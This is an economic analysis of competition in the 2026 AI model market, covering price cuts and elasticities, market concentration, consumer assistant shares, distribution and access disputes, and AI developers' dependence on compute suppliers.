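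*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, estimates an elasticity of 0.78 for groups of similar models from the same developer. This estimate is fragile and rises to 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the whole market. A more robust result is that, when a model's price changes, customers are about fifteen times more responsive in switching between models of the same kind, open or closed, than between the two kinds. That would explain how the 90% discount could last. However, the data end in February 2026, before the largest price cuts.

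### The price war of 2026

In July 2026 the leading American developers still had little reason to cut prices, though large cuts followed within weeks. Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, found in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* that demand for cheap Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp is an American company that sells corporate cards and expense software, so it can see what its customers buy.

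| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in three versions: Luna (cheapest), Terra and Sol (most capable) |
| 27 July | Luna and Terra go to half price on OpenRouter until 14 August |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts Luna's list price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, and leaves Sol's unchanged |
| 17 August | Sol goes to half price on OpenRouter |
| Late September | Anthropic starts to release its Claude 5.5 models, which it promotes as cheaper and more efficient |

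Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that such cuts often come months after a launch, and that cheap Chinese models had put OpenAI and Anthropic under pressure to justify their prices. OpenAI attributed the cuts to lower costs. Willison (2026) quotes its account of how Sol helped rewrite the software that runs the models so that chips spend less time idle. Competition and lower costs may both explain the cuts, since a company whose costs fall can afford to lower its prices in response to a rival.

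OpenAI quickly gained ground on Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports that, among some 120,000 companies using the two developers' models through OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of combined spending on the two fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half in September. Among Ramp's customers, OpenAI moved ahead in mid-September for the first time since December, but Anthropic regained a slim lead within the week. By the week ending 15 November, Anthropic had 58.7% of the AI computing spending that Ramp recorded and OpenAI had 37.2%, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on the German investor site AktienCheck.

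Price was only one reason for these moves. Retool, a software company, switched most of its work to OpenAI, and its chief executive estimates that it spends about 20% less as a result. He also objected to Anthropic's decision to keep data from users of its Fable 5 model for 30 days, because Retool had promised its own customers to delete theirs. Claude had also suffered frequent outages in the spring. The change in shares therefore shows that customers were willing to switch, but it doesn't show how much of the switching was due to price.

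### What happened when Luna's price fell by 90%

The half-price offer on OpenRouter comes closer to an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the offer with use in the weeks before. From 30 July, OpenAI's 80% cut and the half-price offer together took 90% off Luna's launch price. Daily use over the whole offer was 13.8 times its earlier level. If Luna had been 90% cheaper throughout, then

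revenue: 0.10 × 13.8 = 1.38, a rise of 38%

elasticity: ln 13.8 / ln 10 ≈ 1.14

Terra's price fell by 60% and its use rose 5.6-fold, a price elasticity of about 1.9. Use of Sol, which stayed at full price during the offer, rose by only 11%.

The calculation for Luna is rough. The discount was only 50% for the first three days, so the true rise in revenue was probably larger. But the models were less than three weeks old when the offer began, and some of the growth would have happened anyway. If Luna would otherwise have grown as much as Sol, its elasticity falls to 1.09.

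Much of the extra business came from rivals. Luna and Terra's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and other developers' losses accounted for about three-quarters of that gain. If every developer had cut prices by 90% at once, each one's sales would have grown less than 13.8-fold, because none could have gained share from the others.

Both models' prices doubled when the offer ended. At an elasticity of 1.14, use should then have fallen by about 55%, but average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the offer. Only about a third of the roughly 100,000 customers who had tried the models came back in those days, and OpenRouter attributes the rise mostly to a few very large users. An elasticity from one episode is a poor guide to the next when a few buyers can outweigh tens of thousands of others.

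### How many developers a business uses

A customer can switch more easily if it already uses several competing suppliers, a practice economists call multi-homing. In the Azure data, the share of companies that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of these companies gave more than 90% of their work to one model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that companies were mostly trying out alternatives, not assigning different tasks to different models.

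Azure data are poorly suited to identifying customers who divide their work between rival developers, because Azure did not offer Claude during this period and only OpenAI's models were widely used there. A company that used two OpenAI models counts as using several models. One that bought GPT from Microsoft and Claude from Amazon may count as using only one.

OpenRouter's data suggest almost the opposite. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that 70% of accounts use at least two developers or hosts, and that the average account uses more than five models. But people join OpenRouter to choose among models, and this count covers more than two years, so it includes customers who left one model for good.

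Ramp's data cover a wider range of businesses. Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of them paid both OpenAI and Anthropic early in 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Only about a fifth paid Anthropic at the start of 2026, so most of its customers must have been OpenAI's customers as well. Kharazian suggests that different teams may prefer different models, in which case the overlap will last, or that companies may be testing a second supplier before they settle on one.

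A company that uses one model at a time may still change it often. Retool switched back and forth between the two developers before it settled mostly on OpenAI. The head of Reevo, a sales-software company, moved work to OpenAI partly to depend less on a single supplier, and said his preference could shift again.

The largest buyers have the most reason to shop around. Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in July 2026 the top 1% of Ramp's businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI, compared with $11.95 at the median firm. Switching to a supplier 20% cheaper would save the heavy user nearly $1,500 per employee each month and the median firm about $2.40. Ramp estimates that 1% of companies account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. The habits of these few large customers therefore matter more to a developer than those of the typical company.

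### Market share depends on what is counted

Published figures for the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) put the market for models on both sides of the 1,800 threshold for high concentration.

| Source | What it counts | Date | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akimitsu | Tokens on OpenRouter | July 2026 | About 1,150 |
| Du | Estimated market shares | Early 2026 | 2,086 |
| Demirer and colleagues | OpenRouter tokens for programming, health or marketing | 2025 | 3,000 to 5,000 |
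| Ramp | Its customers' spending | November 2026 | About 4,830 |

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gets the lowest figure and concludes that models are the least concentrated part of the AI supply chain. The last row comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares in November:

58.7² + 37.2² ≈ 3,446 + 1,384 = 4,830

The remaining 4.1% of spending could add 17 points at most.

Much of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from counting tokens in one and dollars in the other. In late May 2026, Anthropic had about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens but 42% of its revenue, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*. An 11% share adds 121 points to the HHI, while a 42% share adds 1,764, which alone nearly reaches the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Token share is a reasonable measure of how much text a company's models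 process, but revenue share better reflects the company's ability to charge for that processing.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) describes the market as moderately concentrated, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,086, because the paper uses an older threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. The market is highly concentrated by the current US standard. Du had no data on sales volumes and estimated market shares indirectly, so the reported fall in the index from 4,558 in early 2023 is more informative than its exact level.

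OpenRouter's and Ramp's data come from unusual samples. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens. Its users are mostly software developers, many of them at startups, and its data exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. OpenRouter's users chose a service that makes switching easy, so its figures probably understate concentration. Ramp's customers are mainly American and lean towards fast-growing technology companies. Its figures exclude individual developers and may miss models that a business buys as part of a larger cloud bill, which would understate Google's share and overstate the other two companies' shares.

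Market shares would be different again if measured by tokens worldwide. Google reported 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in the spring of 2026, roughly half of Borri and colleagues' estimate for the whole world. But Google uses many of those tokens in its own products, where no customer pays for them.

Revenue is a firmer basis for measuring concentration. OpenAI, Anthropic and the six Chinese developers together take in about $30 billion a quarter. Adding Google makes nine companies, and their HHI is at least about 3,000 whatever Google earns from Gemini. Other sellers, such as Meta and xAI, would together have to earn at least $10 billion a quarter to bring the HHI below 1,800. This calculation combines business sales and consumer subscriptions, which may be separate markets.

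The market is highly concentrated by revenue. But Anthropic's share of the total business that it and OpenAI do on OpenRouter fell from three-quarters to half in nine months, which suggests that even a large share gives a developer little security.

How analysts count customers can also reverse the apparent trend. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports that 34.4% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI. By November the figures were 44.8% and 40.6%. By this count Anthropic's lead grew during the price war, even though OpenAI had caught up in spending on OpenRouter by September. A firm that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $20 million, and a firm that pays both developers counts for both. These percentages are therefore not market shares, and an HHI calculated from them would not be meaningful.

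### Falling prices, market power and margins

Market power is the ability to keep a price above the cost of supplying one more unit. A falling price does not show that a company lacks it, because even a monopolist usually lowers its price when its costs fall. Suppose a monopolist sells 10 − P units at price P, and each unit costs c to produce. Its most profitable price is (10 + c)/2. If c falls from 6 to 2, the price falls from 8 to 6, but the margin on each unit doubles from 2 to 4 and the monopolist's total profit rises.

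The pattern of price cuts suggests that developers have more market power over their best models than over their cheap ones. OpenAI cut the list price of Luna, which faces the most direct competition from cheap open models, by 80% and left Sol's unchanged. In late May, Anthropic's top models cost $25 to $30 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost less than 20 cents. Du finds that prices halve in about 1.1 years among cheap models and 1.5 years among mid-range ones, with no clear trend among the most expensive. The result for the most expensive models is weaker than it looks, because Du assigns models to tiers partly by price, and a model that became cheap enough would drop out of the top tier.

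Average prices can also fall without any developer charging less. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the effective price per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 after the summer's price cuts. Some of that drop came from the cuts, but the average also falls when customers move routine work to cheaper models or reuse more cached text.

Profit margins can't be calculated from these prices, because the cost of running each model is private. Du infers market power from the price of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which cost $15 per million input tokens when DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 for $0.55. Du argues that no company could profitably sell reasoning so cheaply if it were inherently expensive. But Du doesn't show that DeepSeek made a profit at that price, or that the two models cost the same to run.

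Without this number, it is unclear whether the Luna offer increased OpenAI's profit. Revenue rose by 38%, but OpenAI processed 13.8 times as many tokens. If the cost per token stayed the same, the offer increased OpenAI's profit from Luna only if that cost was below about 3% of the launch price. Between 3% and 10%, each token still brought in more than it cost, but total profit fell. Above 10%, OpenAI lost money on every token. Since OpenAI kept the 80% cut after the offer ended, it may have had very high margins at launch, found large savings, or accepted losses to win customers.

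Company accounts also do not show whether developers sell tokens at a profit. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 includes the cost of developing new models, so the company may earn a healthy margin on each token it sells and still lose money overall.

Elasticity offers an indirect test of whether a developer is trying to maximise its current profit. A company that does so sets its price so that

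(P − c) / P = 1 / E

With an elasticity of 1.14, the margin would be 88% of the price. With Lisk's estimate of 0.78, the formula has no sensible solution, because the company could raise its price, lose some customers and still earn more. A developer in that position is giving up profit today. It might do so to win customers who will be valuable later, which is normal in a young market, or because it wants a large share for some other reason. Current elasticity estimates are too close to 1, and too uncertain, to show whether any developer is doing this.

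## Products, distribution and selective access

Customers attracted by low prices can leave within minutes if they buy tokens through a marketplace. Developers therefore also sell finished products that become part of people's habits and work. They try to place these products where people already spend their time, and they sometimes refuse to sell.

### From tokens to finished products

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini answers questions in a conversation. A coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code reads a company's software, changes it and tests the result. A personal agent such as Meta's Muse acts through the user's accounts, for example by sending email or making purchases.

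Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by an investor in Anthropic, puts business spending at $34 billion on coding tools and $25 billion on chatbots. In a year, spending on AI developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion, while spending on other companies' coding tools grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. The developers' share of the coding market rose from less than a quarter to about 70%. Many of the other companies buy their models from the developers they compete with.

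### Channels and bundles

Anthropic and OpenAI sell through their own apps and websites and through cloud companies' marketplaces, where a business can add a model to its existing account. Anthropic fears that these companies will favour their own models in pricing, placement and integration, according to NDTV Profit. The Creators AI's *Fable 5 Shutdown, SpaceX Buys Cursor, OpenAI Recruits McKinsey* reports that OpenAI also put $150 million into a partner network with McKinsey, Accenture and three other large firms in June 2026, and aimed to certify 300,000 consultants by the end of the year.

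Some companies bundle an assistant with something people already use. Google builds Gemini into Android phones and its search engine, Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and Office, and Meta builds Meta AI into WhatsApp. Apple has let iPhone users get ChatGPT's answers through Siri. Bundling makes it hard for a separate product to compete on price. If a bundled assistant is worth $8 a month to someone and costs nothing extra, a rival that charges $20 a month has to be worth more than $28 for that person to choose it.

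### What keeps customers from leaving

Let b be the monthly benefit of a better product, T the number of months it will stay better, and S the one-off cost of moving to it. A customer gains by switching only if

b × T > S

Suppose a rival's assistant is worth $5 a month more to a customer than their current one, and switching takes $30 worth of time and trouble. If the rival's lead will last a year, the customer gains $60 and should switch. If the current supplier will catch up in four months, the gain is only $20 and the customer should stay. Suppliers that catch up quickly hold prices down, but they also make small switching costs more effective at keeping customers, because no lead lasts long enough to justify switching.

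Stored memory is one switching cost. An assistant that has a user's past conversations, preferences and files can give better answers than one without them. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users and describes this stored context as a switching cost, but does not measure its effect. The polling company Morning Consult found that about 29% of consumers cited satisfaction with their current AI as a reason not to switch, and that this was the only reason to become noticeably more common. People who stay because they are satisfied are not locked in, though good memory may contribute to their satisfaction.

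Personal agents could be harder to leave than assistants. A user who changes agents has to reconnect email, calendar and payment accounts, set up recurring tasks again, and trust new software not to make expensive mistakes. Shared technical standards could make switching easier. There is little evidence yet on how much these connections discourage users from switching. According to the newsletter Big Technology, Muse users open the app almost as often as ChatGPT and Claude users do but spend less time in it. This shows regular use, but it doesn't show whether users would find it hard to leave.

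Businesses also tune their instructions, tests and software to a particular model. OpenAI designed Codex to get the most out of its own GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the market research company IDC (2026). But Retool's moves between OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that retuning was manageable for at least one software company. Menlo Ventures reports that agents generate 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, where changing the model behind an agent can be as simple as changing a setting. A business may find it harder to replace the tool its staff have learned to use than the model inside it.

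In Zou's survey, 20% of Copilot's users had a plan paid for by an employer or school and 8% paid for one themselves, so most users with a paid plan depend on somebody else's purchasing decision. Company contracts have not kept rivals out, however. Big Technology reports that logins to Claude through company accounts, which the analytics firm Similarweb treats as a sign of business use, roughly quadrupled in about half a year.

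Default placement has had mixed results. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief on app use, reports that Gemini's share of daily users of leading chatbot apps in the United States rose from about 13% to 25% between August 2025 and February 2026. Google's control of Android and Search probably helped, but the company also released Gemini 3 during those months. According to Apptopia's September brief, Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84% of its daily American users between March and July 2026, although Windows includes Copilot. Meta AI overtook Gemini that summer as the country's second most used chatbot app, but its churn rate, the share of users who stop using a product, was 53%.

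These counts leave out people who use an assistant inside Windows, Search or WhatsApp, so they understate the effect of defaults. Even so, defaults seem better at getting people to try an assistant than at keeping them. That first try may be valuable, since PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* suggests that many people never compare alternatives. But Claude, whose developer has no phone, search engine or office suite, rose from 1.4% of daily app users in January 2026 to 14.9% in September.

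### How many assistants people use

Most people use one assistant regularly and try others occasionally. In the second quarter of 2026, 86% of American chatbot app users relied on one app, 11% on two and 3% on three or more, according to Apptopia's July brief, counting only apps that a person opened at least five times in a month. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) reports that for most of 2025 fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users even visited another big provider.

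Zou found much more variety. Four in five respondents had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different main assistants for different kinds of tasks. The shares who had used each of eight assistants in the past month add up to an average of 2.9 assistants per person. This does not contradict the 86%, because Zou counts even a single use and includes websites and built-in assistants as well as apps. Zou also recruited respondents through an online survey panel, whose members may be keener on new technology than most people.

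Trying a second assistant usually does little to reduce use of the first. Apptopia compared people's daily use of their existing app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a rival. Grok users who added ChatGPT or Claude, and Claude users who added ChatGPT, spent more time with their old app. Only ChatGPT users who added Claude used their old app less, by 13.5%. People may download a second assistant because they are using AI more in general, which would hide some of the competition between the two. Apptopia's June brief reported that 65.8% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT in May 2026.

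### How fast consumer shares moved in 2026

ChatGPT lost share to Gemini and Claude over the year, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports Similarweb's counts of website visits, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports each company's share of users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that combines website and app sessions.

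| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits worldwide, October 2025 to September 2026 | 71.8% → 56.4% | 13.6% → 25.0% | 2.3% → 9.6% | Infobae |
| Daily app users, January to September 2026 | 41.8% → 30.7% | Not given | 1.4% → 14.9% | Big Technology |
| Users worldwide, end of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | PYMNTS |
| Main assistant of American users, June 2026 | 58% | 25% | 7% | Zou |
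| Website and app sessions, September 2026 | Over 81% | Not given | Not given | EconoTimes |

The HHI based on website visits fell from about 5,400 to 3,900 in eleven months, but the market is still highly concentrated. ChatGPT's monthly visits rose from 5.7 billion in January to 5.9 billion in September, while its rivals grew faster. Its share of sessions is much higher than its share of users, perhaps because a person who opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts ten times. The fall in its share of daily app users may partly reflect Apptopia's addition of Meta AI to its monthly comparison in the middle of the year. If the January figure excludes Meta AI, ChatGPT's comparable share in September was about 37%.

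Claude's growth had little to do with price. Infobae links it to February television advertisements that promoted Claude as ad-free, just as ChatGPT began showing adverts to its free users, and to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Consumers do seem to value privacy and the absence of advertising. In Zou's survey, people's choices between hypothetical plans implied that they would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers and $11.20 to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. Claude later lost some of its gains, with its share of daily app users in the United States falling from 16.6% in July to 14.4% in August, according to Apptopia.

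### Choosing whom to supply

Developers sometimes turn customers away for both safety and commercial reasons. OpenAI gave only a limited group access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, and presented the tools around it as a defensive programme, according to the news site NeuronFeed. The usual safety argument for limiting access is that a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Limiting access also has a commercial benefit, because rivals cannot easily distil a model they cannot use. Developers have limited some other releases because a government asked them to.

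Contracts can also restrict what customers do with a model's answers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to develop competing models. This ban is plainly meant to protect OpenAI's business by making it harder for rivals to catch up. xAI's own terms are similar, according to OpenAI. Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok, Generative AI Newsletter reports.

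In June 2025 Anthropic cut off Claude access for Windsurf, a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI would buy it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships.

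OpenAI planned a similar step in 2026 after SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor. In August, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and would not supply its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives two reasons: Musk's companies had broken contracts before, and more capable models made OpenAI more accountable for how customers used them. IDC pointed out that the decision would also help Codex, which competes with Cursor.

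The threat was weaker than it looked. Cursor said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic, and within hours Anthropic promised more compute for Claude in Cursor, according to Euronext. A year earlier, Anthropic had refused to supply a competitor's coding tool. It may have been willing to supply Cursor, which also belonged to a competitor, because it was renting data-centre capacity from Cursor's owner.

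OpenAI reversed its decision on 2 December. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that Cursor, now called Grok Build, will get OpenAI's newest models, including Astra, under stronger rules on how SpaceX may use them and their outputs. The reversal fits the market framing fairly well, because OpenAI agreed to supply a rival once it had acceptable terms. But those terms may also make it harder for SpaceX to improve Grok by distillation, which would matter to OpenAI in a contest for control too.

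### Disputes over distribution

Two of Musk's companies, xAI and the social network X, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025. They argued that ChatGPT was the only chatbot built into the iPhone, so only it could learn from prompts sent from hundreds of millions of phones, and that Apple ranked rival apps lower in its store (MacTech, *Federal judge blocks Elon Musk’s ridiculous lawsuit against Apple*, 2026). Apple and OpenAI deny the claims and say their deal was never exclusive (PYMNTS, *Musk Firms Drop Apple Antitrust Suit but Continue Case Against OpenAI*, 2026).

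In September 2026 Musk's companies asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI. The terms of the settlement with Apple have not been published, and the judge refused to let OpenAI see them, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). The dismissal therefore leaves open whether the iPhone deal harmed competition. ChatGPT's falling share makes it harder to argue that the deal shut rivals out, though it might have fallen further without the deal.

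The European case against Meta has gone further. On 15 October 2025 Meta banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach customers on WhatsApp, leaving Meta AI as the only one available there. In March 2026 it let them back in for a fee. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the fee was equivalent in practice to the ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days.

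This was only the second time the Commission had issued such an interim order under its current rules. It acted before finishing its investigation because it feared that rivals might lose their chance to compete in a young market before it reached a final decision. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover.

Meta said it would appeal, and complained that European businesses that pay for WhatsApp's services would be subsidising OpenAI and other large companies (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It had argued earlier that WhatsApp is not a key channel for chatbots because people can find them in app stores and on websites. The data on defaults give this argument some support, but the Commission rejected it in its full decision, published in October (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).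 The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. Turkey's competition authority has issued a similar order, and noted that users could not remove Meta AI's icon from WhatsApp (Mondaq, *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*).

Meta was easier to challenge because it had opened WhatsApp to rivals and then shut them out. According to Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?*, European authorities generally have to show that rivals cannot do without access when a dominant company refuses it from the start, but the threshold is lower when the company withdraws access it has already given. This could discourage companies from opening their platforms, since one that never lets rivals in runs less legal risk than one that lets them in and later shuts them out.

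The European Union could avoid this problem with its Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. Virtual assistants are among the ten kinds of service the act covers, but the Commission has never applied it to one (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). In April 2026 the Commission reviewed the act and saw no need to amend it for AI.

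## Compute contracts, bottlenecks and dependence on rivals

A developer that loses its place on WhatsApp can still reach users through its own app, but it can't serve any of them without chips. Developers get compute through a chain of suppliers. Some have few or no competitors, and several of those closest to the developer sell AI models themselves.

### From lithography to the developer

Chipmakers need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to make the most advanced chips. These machines use very short-wavelength light to print very fine circuits on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Chip factories, almost all of them in Taiwan, use the machines to make processors. Advanced packaging then joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. The result is an accelerator, the kind of chip that Nvidia sells and cloud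 companies rent to developers.

The table gives Akimitsu's figures for each step, as of July 2026.

| Step | Main suppliers | HHI | What they can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 | New machines and their upkeep |
| Fabrication of leading chips | Factories in Taiwan, 92% | Not given | Production slots |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | Assembly of finished accelerators |
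| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% together | 4,174 | Memory chips |
| Accelerators | One company, 86% | Not given | Early or large deliveries |
| Cloud | Three largest companies, 63% together | 1,410 | Rented capacity |

How quickly a supplier's refusal would hurt an AI developer depends on where the supplier sits in the supply chain. If ASML stopped selling machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they own, and the shortage would build over years. If TSMC stopped packaging a company's chips, deliveries would stop within months. A cloud company could cut off a developer almost at once if their contract allowed it. Governments can also intervene at any of these steps through export controls.

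Electricity is also a bottleneck, because developers can't run their chips without it. No single company controls the supply, so Akimitsu gives it no HHI, but a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid, up from less than two in 2008.

### How Akimitsu measures concentration

Researchers usually describe each step of the supply chain in its own units, such as revenue for cloud services or tonnes for minerals. To compare the steps, Akimitsu converts these figures to market shares and calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, for each. The index rises from about 1,150 for models to nearly 10,000 for lithography.

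Each figure has one of four labels showing how directly it was observed. "Measured" figures come from counts or official statistics, such as the US Geological Survey's data on gallium, a metal used in some chips. "Derived" figures are calculated from measured ones. "Modeled" figures are documented estimates, such as an industry body's figures for cobalt refining shares. "Proxy" figures substitute for something nobody has measured well, such as cloud revenue in place of the amount of computing equipment each company has installed.

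Akimitsu's method is meant to avoid exaggerating concentration. Where a source groups small suppliers together, the index omits their squared shares. For example, if two named companies hold 60% and 20% of a market and unnamed ones hold the rest, the index is 3,600 + 400 = 4,000. If a single company held the unnamed 20%, the true figure would be 4,400.

The least reliable inputs are the shares for chips and cloud services, which come from market research companies such as TrendForce, Counterpoint and Synergy. Squaring a share magnifies any error in it. If TSMC did 80% of advanced packaging instead of 90%, its contribution would fall from 8,100 to 6,400, still far above the 1,800 threshold. The result for cloud services is less certain. The OECD's estimate for 2023 puts the cloud market above the threshold, while Akimitsu's figure for 2025 is 1,410. Either the market became less concentrated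 or the two sources define it differently.

The figures also mix companies with countries. Gallium scores 9,804 because China produces 99% of it, but several Chinese producers could compete with one another. They act as a single supplier only when the Chinese government controls their exports. Whether the index counts companies or countries also makes a large difference for frontier models. An index based on the number of models each developer releases is around 500, while one based on developers' nationality rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models.

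The overall pattern holds despite these problems, because the gap between cloud services and packaging is much larger than any plausible error. This pattern is awkward for competition policy because an American authority can review a merger between a cloud company and a developer but can't create a competitor to ASML.

### Price and availability

A concentrated supplier can do harm by charging more or by not supplying at all. Which of these matters more depends on how much of the buyer's cost the input accounts for. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, pᵢ the price of an input and xᵢ the quantity of it in each unit. The input's share of the cost is

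θᵢ = pᵢxᵢ / C

If the input's price rises by a small amount dpᵢ, each unit costs xᵢ × dpᵢ more. The maker could use a little less of the input, but it has already chosen the cheapest mix, so a small change saves almost nothing. Dividing the increase by C gives

dC / C = θᵢ × dpᵢ / pᵢ

The elasticity of a product's cost with respect to an input's price is the input's share of that cost. If an accelerator costs $10,000 to make and contains $10 worth of gallium, the share is 0.1%. Tripling the price of gallium adds $20, or 0.2%, to the cost of the accelerator. But if the accelerator can't work without gallium, losing the supply stops production.

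China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu argues that China's power over the supply comes from its factories rather than its geology. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, which is common, and existing ore processing could yield about five times current production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. Other countries could therefore rebuild the supply, but that would take years, and private investors might not fund it for fear that Chinese producers would undercut them again.

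Rented compute is a far larger cost. In the third quarter of 2026, it made up $9.9 billion, or 56%, of Anthropic's $17.5 billion in operating costs. A 10% rise in its price would have added almost $1 billion to those costs and nearly tripled the quarter's operating loss.

When demand exceeded what its long-term contracts could supply, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter at much higher prices. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Developers also can't always get chips quickly, even if they can pay for them. Anthropic told investors that TSMC had at times been unable to meet demand, according to Hindustan Times.

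### What Anthropic has promised to pay

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic had purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, almost all for compute. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Earlier reports put the total at $417 billion, but National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that the first public version of the prospectus left the table of obligations blank.

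The next table combines contract terms from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) with later figures from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). TPUs (Tensor Processing Units) are AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom helps produce.

| Supplier | Main hardware | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic cancel? |
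|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs, leased | About $161.2bn | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3bn | July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Amazon's own and other chips | At least $110.0bn | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips | At least $44.9bn | May 2033 | Only for breach or missed delivery |
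| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6bn | 2033 | Only for breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3bn | 2034 | Partly; $34.9bn depends on a building lease |
| AMD | AMD chips | Probably over $20bn | Not given | Only if AMD breaks the contract |

The amounts mix minimums, maximums and estimates, so they don't add up to the published total. That total also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of likely spending, which has no fixed price.

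The near-term payments are the firmest. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the year after 30 September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The remaining payments run to 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total is subject to conditions, such as a supplier's ability to raise money, or to cancellation rights, but only $4.3 billion of that is due in the first year.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future service, while Anthropic had minimum purchase commitments of $265.6 billion and another $321.4 billion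 in leases that had not started. Anthropic's obligations came to about $54 for every dollar its customers had committed.

Fixed costs magnify the effect of a fall in sales. Suppose a developer has revenue of $80 billion a year and owes $50 billion for compute, which leaves $30 billion for everything else. If revenue drops by 25%, to $60 billion, the remainder falls by two-thirds, to $10 billion. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which passes some of this risk to those customers.

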